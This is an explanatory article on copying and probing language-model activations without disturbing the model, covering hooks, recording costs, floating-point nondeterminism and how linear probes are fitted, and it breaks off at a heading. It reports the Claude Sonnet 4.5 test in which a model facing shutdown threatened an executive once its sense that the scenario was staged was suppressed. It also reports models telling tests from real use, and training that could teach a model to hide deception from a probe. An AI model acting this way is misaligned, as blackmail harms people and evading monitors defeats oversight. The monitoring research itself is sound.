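# Reading activations from many neural network units without disturbing the model

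## What is read when a network's activations are read?

An artificial neural network takes in numbers that stand for a text or an image, transforms them through a series of layers, and produces numbers that stand for an answer. The intermediate results, called activations, sit in the computer's memory for at least a moment, so anyone who runs the network can copy them. Reading activations means copying these values while the network runs as usual, then working out what they indicate about the input or the upcoming output. Researchers do this to study what networks represent internally, and AI companies now do it to monitor language models for misuse.

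A *unit* is one number in the network's internal state, such as the output of one artificial neuron. (In brain recording, the same word means a source of electrical spikes that software has distinguished from neighbouring sources.) A unit's *activation* is its value on a given input. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how each layer transforms what it receives. A *forward pass* is one computation from input to output with the weights fixed.

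### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in small pieces called tokens. For example, a model with 32 layers might read the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the" and keep 4,096 numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large model of that period, has 96 layers.

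Software first splits the text into tokens, in this example one per word. For each token, the model looks up its embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Each of the five token positions has its own stream.

A layer adds to the stream twice. Its first part, attention, moves information between positions. At "sat", an attention head computes a weight for that position and for each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream at "sat". The vector at "sat" can then carry information about the cat. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes an MLP neuron as computing a weighted sum of the stream's values, passing the sum through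 a nonlinear function, and adding a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Interpretability researchers call the first step "reading from" the stream and the last "writing to" it.

If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, then

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention output(ℓ, t) + MLP output(ℓ, t)

and, applying this from the first layer onwards, h(ℓ, t) equals the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added at that position. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each part uses it. After layer 32 the model multiplies the vector at the last position, the second "the", by a final matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "mat" wins, it joins the text and the process repeats for the new position.

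The values of all units at one layer and one token position form an *activation vector*. The example sentence has 5 × 32 = 160 of these vectors in the residual stream alone, or 655,360 numbers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) records activations with a hook, a short piece of code attached to a layer, which saves a table with one row per token and one column per dimension. The study records at two places in each layer, the residual stream and the attention output before it joins the stream. "The activations at layer 12" can mean either of these two different sets of values.

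So anyone taking a reading has to choose a place in this grid. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes one vector per token from a single layer in the middle of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reads the final position of the prompt, just before the answer begins, for one task and averages over the generated tokens for others. The final position is a natural choice because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "cat" cannot depend on "sat", and only the last token's vector can depend on the whole sentence.

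Where activations are read can decide the result, so a failed reading at one location is weak evidence about other locations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared activations on tasks framed as tests with activations on the same tasks framed as real use, reading at the last token of the prompt. In five of its six models, activations under the two framings differed most clearly in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the framings could be told apart only in the first few layers, and the readout was near chance after that.

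### A concept as a direction

A single neuron sometimes responds to one recognisable concept, such as "cat" or "past tense", but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. A sketch with two units and invented values shows how a concept can be present even when no single unit stands for it.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
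| The cat slept | −0.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| The dog sleeps | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| The dog slept | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

No cut-off on unit 1 separates cats from dogs, because "The dog sleeps" gives 1.6, which lies between the two cat values. Unit 2 has the same problem with "The dog slept". A combination of the two units does separate them, as we can see by plotting the four inputs as points, with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis, and drawing an arrow from the origin towards (0.6, 0.8). Both cat sentences lie at a distance of 2 along the arrow, and both dog sentences lie at 0. The weighted sum in the last column measures this distance, which is called the projection onto the direction. A second arrow at right angles to the first, towards (0.8, −0.6), separates the tenses, with a projection of 2 for the present and −2 for the past. The two units together represent both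 concepts, but neither concept corresponds to a single unit.

A third arrow in the same plane could not be at right angles to both of the others, so its readings would mix with theirs. This crowding probably occurs on a large scale in real networks, and researchers call the result superposition. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

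In a real model the arrow has thousands of components, and researchers estimate it from examples. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes about the simplest method, using an imaginary network of three neurons. The method is to record the activations on many texts about cats, average them, and take the arrow from the origin to the average, say (0.8, 0, 0.35). A probe, a small readout trained on labelled examples, is a more careful version of the same idea.

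Another reason to prefer directions in the residual stream is that, apart from the normalisation steps, the transformer's arithmetic doesn't treat any individual coordinate as special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. Every coordinate would then hold different values, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 1,017 to have a meaning of its own, whereas a direction keeps its meaning if it is rotated with the space. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so it can make sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

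A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often modelled as a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the word more strictly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the associated behaviour. Copied activations can show that a structure predicts a concept, but showing that it has a causal effect requires an experiment.

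The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis. In its strong form, an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. In its weak form, only some concepts are represented as directions. Successful probes on many models support the weak form, but researchers have also found curved and multi-dimensional structures that no single direction can represent. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings, which seems right.

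### Reading and intervening

All the methods so far leave the calculation unchanged. An *intervention* changes activations or weights to test the effect on the output. Steering adds a vector, such as a multiple of the cat direction, to the residual stream. Ablation removes something, for instance by setting a unit to zero or subtracting the vector's component along a direction. Patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on a different input.

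Suppose the cat direction gives a high reading at the last position of "The cat sat on the". This shows that a weighted sum can extract information about the cat from the activations there, but it doesn't show whether the model's preference for "mat" depends on that information. To find out, a researcher would remove the direction from the activations during the forward pass and see whether the probability of "mat" changes.

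Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used both steps, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report of July 2026. The researchers gave the model the role of an email assistant that learns of an affair involving the executive who plans to shut it down. The model never blackmailed the executive. A readout showed the concepts "fake" and "fictional" active before the answer began, which suggested that the model represented the scenario as staged. The readout alone did not establish whether these concepts influenced the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model threatened the executive in some runs, so its good behaviour had depended at least partly on the patterns they had read.

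The same vector can be used for both reading and steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts, scaled it to length one for reading, and rescaled the original for steering. What a study has shown therefore depends on whether the researchers changed the forward pass, not on how they computed the direction.

Interventions also have a weakness, because they show how an altered network behaves. The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers injected concept patterns into Claude models. When they injected a pattern too strongly, the model's answers broke down, which the researchers compared to brain damage. A strong enough intervention can put a network into states that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal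 little about normal use. Passive reading avoids this problem because it analyses values from the network's unaltered computation.

### From thermometers to monitors

Researchers were analysing the hidden units of small networks by the early 1990s. The linear probe got its name later, from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained each one to name the object in the picture, while blocking the probes' training signal from reaching the network. They compared the probes to thermometers at many points in a system. Similar studies of language had already been done in 2015, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues.

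In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Part of that fall may have come from the probes having more units to read at later blocks. But error also dropped from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that each have 1,024 channels, so depth mattered too.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a later layer cannot contain more information about a picture than the layers that feed it. A property can still be easier to read from the later layer, because, as Alain and Bengio explain, information can be present without being in a convenient form. The raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain the lion, but a person looking at the bytes would not quickly recognize it. A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract a property, which is narrower than whether the information is present.

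The paper also contains an early warning that successfully reading a property from a network's activations does not show that the network learned to represent it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone cut a probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training.

For years, researchers used probes as a tool for analysis. Probes are now also used for monitoring, largely because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe is extra. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár and colleagues describe. The probe turns the activations on a prompt into a score, which can trigger a safeguard if it exceeds a threshold. In October 2026, OpenAI described a similar first layer in its own monitoring, although its most advanced reinforcement learning runs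 skip that layer and go straight to review by another AI model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

Three questions become practical once a score is used to block requests or call in an investigator. The first is whether recording activations changes the model's output or slows the model down. The second is how much noise other features, rounding errors and a limited supply of examples add to the reading. The third is whether the reading proves that information is present, that the model uses it, or something about what the model will do next.

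## Can activations be recorded without changing what the model does?

Activations can in principle be recorded without changing what the model does, because copying a number from a computer's memory leaves the original in place for the rest of the forward pass. Inserting an electrode into a brain, by contrast, displaces tissue. In practice, requests for some internal values make the software calculate in a different order, and most requests slow it down. A large model's arithmetic also isn't perfectly repeatable, so two recordings of the same sentence can differ even when neither disturbed the model.

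### A recording, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to record the residual stream after layer 12 of the example model while it processes "The cat sat on the". Developers commonly write language models in PyTorch, a software library in which each layer is an object called a module. The researcher attaches a function called a hook to layer 12's module and runs the forward pass. After the layer computes its output, PyTorch passes that output to the hook as a table (or *tensor*) with five rows and 4,096 columns.

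The hook has to clone each tensor it records, which copies the values into new memory. In PyTorch, saving a tensor under a new name normally saves only a pointer to the same memory. If a later step of the model overwrote that memory, the recording would change without warning, and editing the recording during the run would also change the model's own values.

The copy also needs detaching. PyTorch can record how it computed each value, and training uses this record to calculate gradients, which measure how much the result would change if each weight changed slightly. A saved tensor that stays attached to this record keeps the whole record in memory. The hooks in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* clone and detach every tensor for this reason, except in one test that needed the gradients.

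Finally, the software moves the copy from the GPU, the processor that runs the model, to ordinary memory or a disk, and the researcher removes the hook. *diagNNose* (2020), a library for analysing an earlier generation of language models, organised its workflow around saving activations. Researchers extract them once, write them to disk, and then run as many analyses on them as they like.

None of this reaches layer 13, which receives the same five rows as it would have without the hook. The copy does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula for the residual stream.

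A recording that leaves the model undisturbed can still be wrong. Some training setups save memory by discarding activations during the forward pass and recomputing them to calculate gradients. A hook then fires twice for a single input, which makes activation counts too high. The recording system in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) skips the second firing.

### How a recording stops being passive

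A hook that reads a value can also overwrite it. According to PyTorch's reference page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the model continues with the original output if the hook returns nothing, but if the hook returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the output. Returning the detached copy by mistake would leave the model's answer unchanged, because the numbers are identical, but it would break the record of operations that training relies on.

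Researchers often use this mechanism for interventions. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents a tool for recording and editing activations, includes an example in which ordinary PyTorch hooks patch an activation in Llama-3.1-8B and change the model's prediction from "Paris" to "Rome". According to *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), the popular tool TransformerLens has built-in hook points where a user's function can either read or modify activations. So a reader can't tell that a study was passive just because it used hooks. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a plug-in for the widely used serving program vLLM, calls reading activations "passive programming" and modifying them "active programming".

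Less obviously, requesting an internal value can switch the software to a different calculation. Attention is the usual example. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists several implementations of the same computation. The basic one builds the full table of attention weights, with an entry for every pair of tokens. Faster ones work through the table in small blocks and never store the whole table, so they may be unable to return it when a user requests it. According to Hugging Face's 2024 documentation *Add support for sdpa*, one fast version gave a warning in this case and fell back to the slower, basic one. Both versions use the same mathematics but add the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

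The switch can also expose bugs. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* fixed an error in the code for Llama models that appeared when users requested attention weights. The error was in the mask, which determines which tokens each position may attend to, so its effect could be far larger than rounding error. Four other model families had copied the same code. The fix included tests that the fast and basic versions give matching outputs.

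Recording can also interrupt kernel fusion, an optimisation that combines small GPU programs, called kernels, so that an intermediate result can pass from one to the next without a trip through the GPU's main memory. A hook between two kernels forces the software to write the intermediate result out, often in a less precise number format. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, compared the output of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with and without hooks at each location. Hooks at most locations left the output identical to the last bit. In the bfloat16 format, however, recording the queries and keys (the vectors from which an attention head computes its weights) changed the output slightly. In float32, a more precise format, recording was harmless at every location they could record.

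The attention weights could not be recorded in that test, because the fast attention code never stores them. Ko and colleagues' plug-in instead saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights of selected heads afterwards. That seems sensible, though given Yu and colleagues' result, anyone who uses it in bfloat16 should compare outputs with and without the recording.

Copying activations perfectly leaves the forward pass unchanged, but acting on the copies can still change what the user receives or the model itself. For example, a monitor may block an answer because of a probe's score, so the user receives something else. Training is the more serious case. If developers reward a model for a low score on a deception probe, training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the score. The model may come to deceive less, or to represent deception in a form that the probe misses. Because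 the readings would have shaped the model, the probe's earlier accuracy would be poor evidence of its accuracy now.

### What recording costs

Most language models run in number formats that take 2 bytes per value. Recording the residual stream after all 32 layers of the example model therefore takes

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

for each token, or about 262 GB for a million tokens. The same million tokens take up only a few megabytes as text. Recording a single layer brings the total down to about 8.2 GB, and recording a single layer only at the last position of each prompt takes 8.2 GB for a million prompts.

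Attention weights can take more storage than the residual stream because their number grows with the square of the text's length. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, the full attention tables for one text of 1,000 tokens hold about a billion values, or 2 GB. The residual stream for the same text takes 0.26 GB.

A monitor doesn't have to store the activations, because a linear probe can compute its weighted sum on the GPU where they already are and keep only one score per token. Storage is mainly a problem for researchers who don't yet know what they want to look for.

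Speed is harder to deal with. Data has to leave the GPU over a link, and if the hooks produce data faster than the link can carry it, either the model has to pause or the software drops some recordings. Yu and colleagues measured the overhead while a model was processing prompts, which is when it produces activations fastest. A small set of hooks added 13% to 32%, and all 325 hooks, including those for attention weights, added 575% to 726%.

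Hooks can be slow even when they copy little. As *Foundry* (2026) explains, generating text involves many short kernels, and launching them one at a time from the computer's main processor takes up a significant part of the total time. Serving software avoids this with CUDA graphs, which record the sequence of kernels once and then launch it as a unit. An ordinary hook is Python code that needs the main processor in the middle of the sequence, so it can't run inside such a graph.

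Yu and colleagues found that ordinary PyTorch hooks, with seven per layer, had an average overhead of 47% when working through a fixed set of 500 requests. An earlier version of the vLLM Hook plug-in was slower still in live serving. At one request per second, it raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, copies each tensor into a separate GPU buffer as part of the graph, then moves it off the GPU while the model keeps running. Its average overhead was 3.6% on the same test as the PyTorch hooks. These comparisons call for some caution because DMI-Lib's developers ran them, but the explanation for the difference is convincing. Ko and colleagues have since moved vLLM Hook's recording into the graph as well, and they now describe the slowdown in generating text as small.

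Recording inside the graph can slow the model and corrupt the results. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) kept running averages of internal quantities in Qwen2.5-7B while the model was serving requests. The first version cut the number of tokens processed per second by 53%. Changes that included recording at one layer instead of two and halving the work at that layer reduced the loss to 2.3%. The paper also lists errors that corrupt the results without causing a crash. For example, a counter kept on the CPU would stop increasing once the software captured the graph, while the sums on the GPU kept growing, so every average would come out too high.

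### Live recording or replay

Researchers can avoid most of the drawbacks of live recording by saving only the text and running it through the model again later with hooks attached. Since no vector depends on later tokens, processing a finished answer in a single pass produces the same vectors, in exact arithmetic, as generating it one token at a time. Replay also lets researchers choose a different layer later, whereas a live recording of layer 12 contains only that layer.

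The replayed input must match the original exactly, including any hidden instructions that came before the user's message. Saving the token IDs is safer than saving the text, because tokenizing the text again can produce different tokens. The replay must also use the same model weights and any steering applied during the original run.

A replay can't stop an answer in progress, so monitors that block harmful requests have to read activations live. Replay is usually more practical for investigating an event afterward or training a probe. Both methods can also be used together, with a probe that needs little compute running live and investigators replaying the conversations it flags to record as much as they need.

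What replay doesn't guarantee is the same numbers down to the last digit.

### Why the same input gives different numbers

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

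Language models commonly use three number formats, which differ in precision and in the largest value they can hold.

| Format | Bytes per value | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 4 | 0.00000012 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 2 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 2 | 0.0078 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

Every activation in a transformer depends on sums with thousands of terms, so the order of addition has many chances to affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits every time. The post shows that the popular explanation for why the order changes between runs, that a GPU adds up parallel results in whatever order they arrive, is mostly wrong.

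The order of addition changes because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the GPU divides up its sums differently depending on the batch size. When the batch is large, each core can do one complete sum, but when it is small, it is faster to split a sum between cores and add the parts at the end. This changes the rounding even when the user's sentence is the same. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which is random from the user's point of view.

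For this reason, even recording that only copies activations can affect the output indirectly. If it slows down a server or takes up memory meant for requests, the server may form different batches and round differently. Yu and colleagues designed their tool to keep its memory use separate, and it still allowed batches of up to 98% of the normal maximum size.

Replay has a similar effect. During generation, the model processes one new token at a time and takes earlier results from a cache, whereas a replay processes the whole text at once. Thinking Machines Lab points out that attention code often adds up cached and new values separately, so the order of addition depends on how much of the text is already in the cache.

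These tiny differences can lead the model to write different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token so that there was no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

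Kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, made all 1,000 answers identical. They were also slower. A test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the developers had not fully optimised the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another serving program, adopted the approach soon afterwards.

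### Does a probe notice?

Probes usually learn from activations recorded under one set of conditions and then run under others. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much this matters. He recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, each at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in all three number formats. The recordings came from four depths in the model and four positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

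Khatri excluded one combination, Gemma with float16, because it failed. Gemma's activations exceed the largest value that float16 can hold, so every recorded value from the middle of the network onwards was an error code instead of a number.

He then trained 768 probes on two simple tasks, telling positive from negative film reviews and spam from ordinary text messages. A third of the probes were linear and the rest were small neural networks. He trained each probe on recordings made at batch size 4 in one format, and tested it on recordings of the same test examples under every other available combination of batch size and format, for a total of 5,568 tests.

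To measure how far the activations themselves moved, Khatri divided the length of the difference between two recordings of the same vector by the length of the vector. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved the activations by 1.3% for Llama, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Gemma. In float16 the change was about eight times smaller, which matches the gaps in the table above. In float32, nearly all of the prompt vectors from Llama and Qwen were identical to the last bit, and Gemma's differed by less than one part in a million. The noise grew little with depth, with deeper layers typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

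In Gemma, changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did. So keeping a probe in one format doesn't guarantee that it will read the same values every time.

In the 1,392 transfers at the last prompt token, probe accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. But accuracy stays the same if one verdict becomes wrong and another becomes right, so Khatri also ran the same probe on pairs of recordings and counted how many individual verdicts changed. For this comparison he used probes trained in float32 that read the final layer.

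| Position read | Verdicts changed, all texts | Same tokens in both runs | Tokens differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. By the 20th generated token, the overall rate was 2.76%. Based on the figures in the table, roughly 96% of the changed verdicts at that position came from texts where the two runs had generated different tokens, though these texts made up only about a fifth of the comparisons. When both recordings were in float32 and only the batch size differed, no verdicts changed in 201,960 comparisons across all four positions.

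A small change in rounding is much more likely to change the model's next token than a probe's classification. Suppose "mat" and "sofa" have scores of 14.31 and 14.28. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers in this range are 0.0625 apart, so a small change in rounding can put "sofa" ahead in one of two runs. That run then takes "sofa" as input for everything that follows, so the two runs process different texts from there. A probe with two possible answers is usually further from its threshold. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered 2.1% of the models' first generated tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' classifications on the same prompt activations. By the 20th token, the two runs were on different tokens for 25% of texts.

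Another result supports this explanation. Among texts that diverged, between 12.5% and 15.8% of the probe's verdicts changed, whichever change of format or batch size caused the divergence. The size of the rounding error affected how often texts diverged, but had little effect on the share of verdicts that changed once they did.

The verdicts also switched about equally often in each direction, with 6,671 going one way and 6,813 the other at the 20th token. A monitor in this situation would gain about as many false alarms as it lost detections, and its overall ranking of examples would hardly change. For a user whose request falls near the threshold, being blocked would still be a matter of luck.

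The 12.9% figure does not apply directly to safety monitors. Khatri's labels describe the prompt. A film review is positive or negative whatever the model writes after it, so two different verdicts on the same review cannot both be correct. A monitor that checks whether an *answer* is harmful classifies the generated text, so if two runs produce different answers, different verdicts may both be correct.

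For monitors that read generated text, Khatri recommends using kernels that don't depend on the batch size, or replaying the text deterministically before applying the probe. Replay would make the verdict on a given answer repeatable, which is useful in an audit, but the model could still give a different answer next time. He also recommends that developers report how many individual verdicts change, which in his data was between two and nine times the change in accuracy.

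This is one study by one author, with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two easy tasks. The batches were small compared with those of a busy commercial server. For Llama and Qwen, the float32 runs needed a larger GPU than the others, so comparisons between float32 and the shorter formats reflect a change of GPU as well as a change of format. Khatri trained each probe only once, so it isn't clear how a change of 0.47 points compares with the change from retraining the probe. He expects real safety probes to be more sensitive, since they have harder cases to separate and need thresholds that cause very few false alarms.

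The result for prompts is probably the safest to generalise because the margin is so large, but the study covers only models that use all their weights for every token. Many larger models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and a near-tie between sub-networks could flip just as one between "mat" and "sofa" does. The activations would then differ by much more than rounding error, even though the text was the same.

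## How does a probe combine many units into one reading?

The table of cat and dog sentences combined two units using invented weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A linear probe on a real model needs thousands of weights, which researchers have to find from examples. A probe can use some units to cancel the noise in others, so giving the largest weights to the units that respond most strongly to the property usually isn't the best choice.

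### From labelled examples to a score

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects whether a text is about a cat. She collects 10,000 short texts, half of them about cats, runs each one through the example model, and records the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token. She now has a table with 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns, with each row labeled 1 for cat or 0 for no cat.

The labels need care, because a probe learns from anything that separates the two groups. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write the training texts, and the first batch relied too heavily on particular words. They changed the procedure and removed texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. Even so, the finished probe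 classified a question about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. The classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The probe itself is one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of 4,096 weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant that sets the threshold between "no" and "yes". The sigmoid converts w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a sum of 2 becomes 0.88. The sigmoid never changes which of two texts scores higher, so it matters only if p is treated as a probability.

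The quickest way to get w is to average the cat rows, average the other rows and subtract:

w = Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the *difference-of-means* direction. It requires no fitting, and it doesn't account for how much the activations vary within each group. The more common method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

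### A unit with no signal can improve the reading

For example, a probe for texts about cats might read two units. The first averages 1 on texts about cats and 0 on other texts. The second averages 0 on both, so it carries no information about cats on its own. Within each class of text, both units have a standard deviation of 1, and they have a *noise correlation* of 0.8, which means that when one is above its class average, the other usually is too. In a language model, most of this noise comes from other differences between texts, such as tense, length and tone, and little of it is random.

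*Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the two classes' mean readings divided by the standard deviation within a class. The first unit alone has a d′ of 1. If its readings are normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the means, its accuracy is 69%. The second unit alone has a d′ of 0, so its accuracy is 50%.

Now subtract 0.8 times the second unit from the first. The means are still 1 apart, because the second unit has the same mean in both classes. But the variance within a class falls from 1 to

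1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

so the standard deviation is 0.6 and d′ rises to 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. Accuracy goes up to 80%. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random cat text scores above a random other text, rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

The second unit helps because it measures the noise in the first. If both units read 1, the first unit's high value is probably shared noise, and the best probe gives a 0.30 probability of a cat. If the first reads 1 and the second reads −1, the first is high even though noise probably lowered it, so the probability rises to 0.97.

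The general recipe is *linear discriminant analysis*:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists how much each unit varies within a class and how each pair of units varies together. In the example, Δμ is (1, 0), and Σ has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The formula gives (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). No other weighted sum of the two units has a higher d′.

The difference of means is the best direction if the noise is equally large in every unit and uncorrelated between units. The discriminant allows correlations but assumes they are the same in both classes. If the activations in each class also follow a normal distribution, no readout of any kind is more accurate, and the sigmoid gives the exact probability. Logistic regression assumes only that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the units, so it is the safer default when there are plenty of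 examples.

### When there are more units than examples

For 4,096 units, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If a researcher has only 1,000 examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so she can't use the formula as it stands. Logistic regression also has trouble when there are more weights than examples. It can nearly always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, so perfect accuracy on those texts is not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

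The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large weights. With the common penalty of α/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights for n examples satisfy

w = (1 / αn) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

where the sum runs over the training examples, and yᵢ and pᵢ are the label and the probe's probability for example i. So the direction is a weighted sum of training activations, and the examples that the probe gets most wrong count most. If the penalty is very strong, the probe gives nearly the same probability to every text, and the sum comes out proportional to the difference of means. A weaker penalty lets the weights exploit correlations between units.

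The discriminant has a similar adjustable parameter, a constant λ added to the diagonal of Σ. Adding it makes the matrix invertible and pulls the result towards the difference of means. In the two-unit example, λ = 1 gives the middle row of this table. The last two columns show what happens if the probe is later applied to texts on which the two units' noise is uncorrelated.

| Weights | d′ at correlation 0.8 | Accuracy | d′ at correlation 0 | Accuracy |
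|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 69% | 1.00 | 69% |
| (1, −0.4) | 1.39 | 76% | 0.93 | 68% |
| (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 80% | 0.78 | 65% |

The weights that worked best on the original texts work worst on the new ones, because subtracting the second unit now only adds noise. A probe that cancels noise well depends on the noise staying the same, so a somewhat cruder probe may be better if the texts are likely to change.

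Researchers choose the strength of the penalty by testing on examples that they left out of training. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded activations while a model reasoned in writing, copied each one into a run where the model had to answer at once, and labelled it by whether the answer was right. They divided the questions into five groups and kept all the activations from a question together, because activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other and a random split would have put near-copies of the training examples into the test. To test on one group, they picked the best of eight penalties using only the other four groups, then trained a probe on those four. Over 25 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B.

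Researchers need to choose the layer in the same way, because trying 80 layers and reporting the best test score would overstate the probe's performance. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, though layer 30 did slightly better in a later run. Neighbouring layers often give similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mehrafarin and Konstas got AUROCs of 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838 at layers 27, 29 and 31.

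Sometimes only one class is scarce, as when a developer has thousands of examples of honest behaviour and three of deception. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes under this kind of imbalance, using 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Training on all the negative examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty), instead of only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

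The discriminant formula suggests this is because negative examples help estimate how the units vary together, even though they don't help estimate the mean of the positive class. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the gain shrank to 0.012. Different noise in text messages could explain this, but they didn't test that explanation. They had no positive examples to spare for choosing a penalty, so they fixed it in advance, as a developer with three examples would have to.

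### What a large weight means

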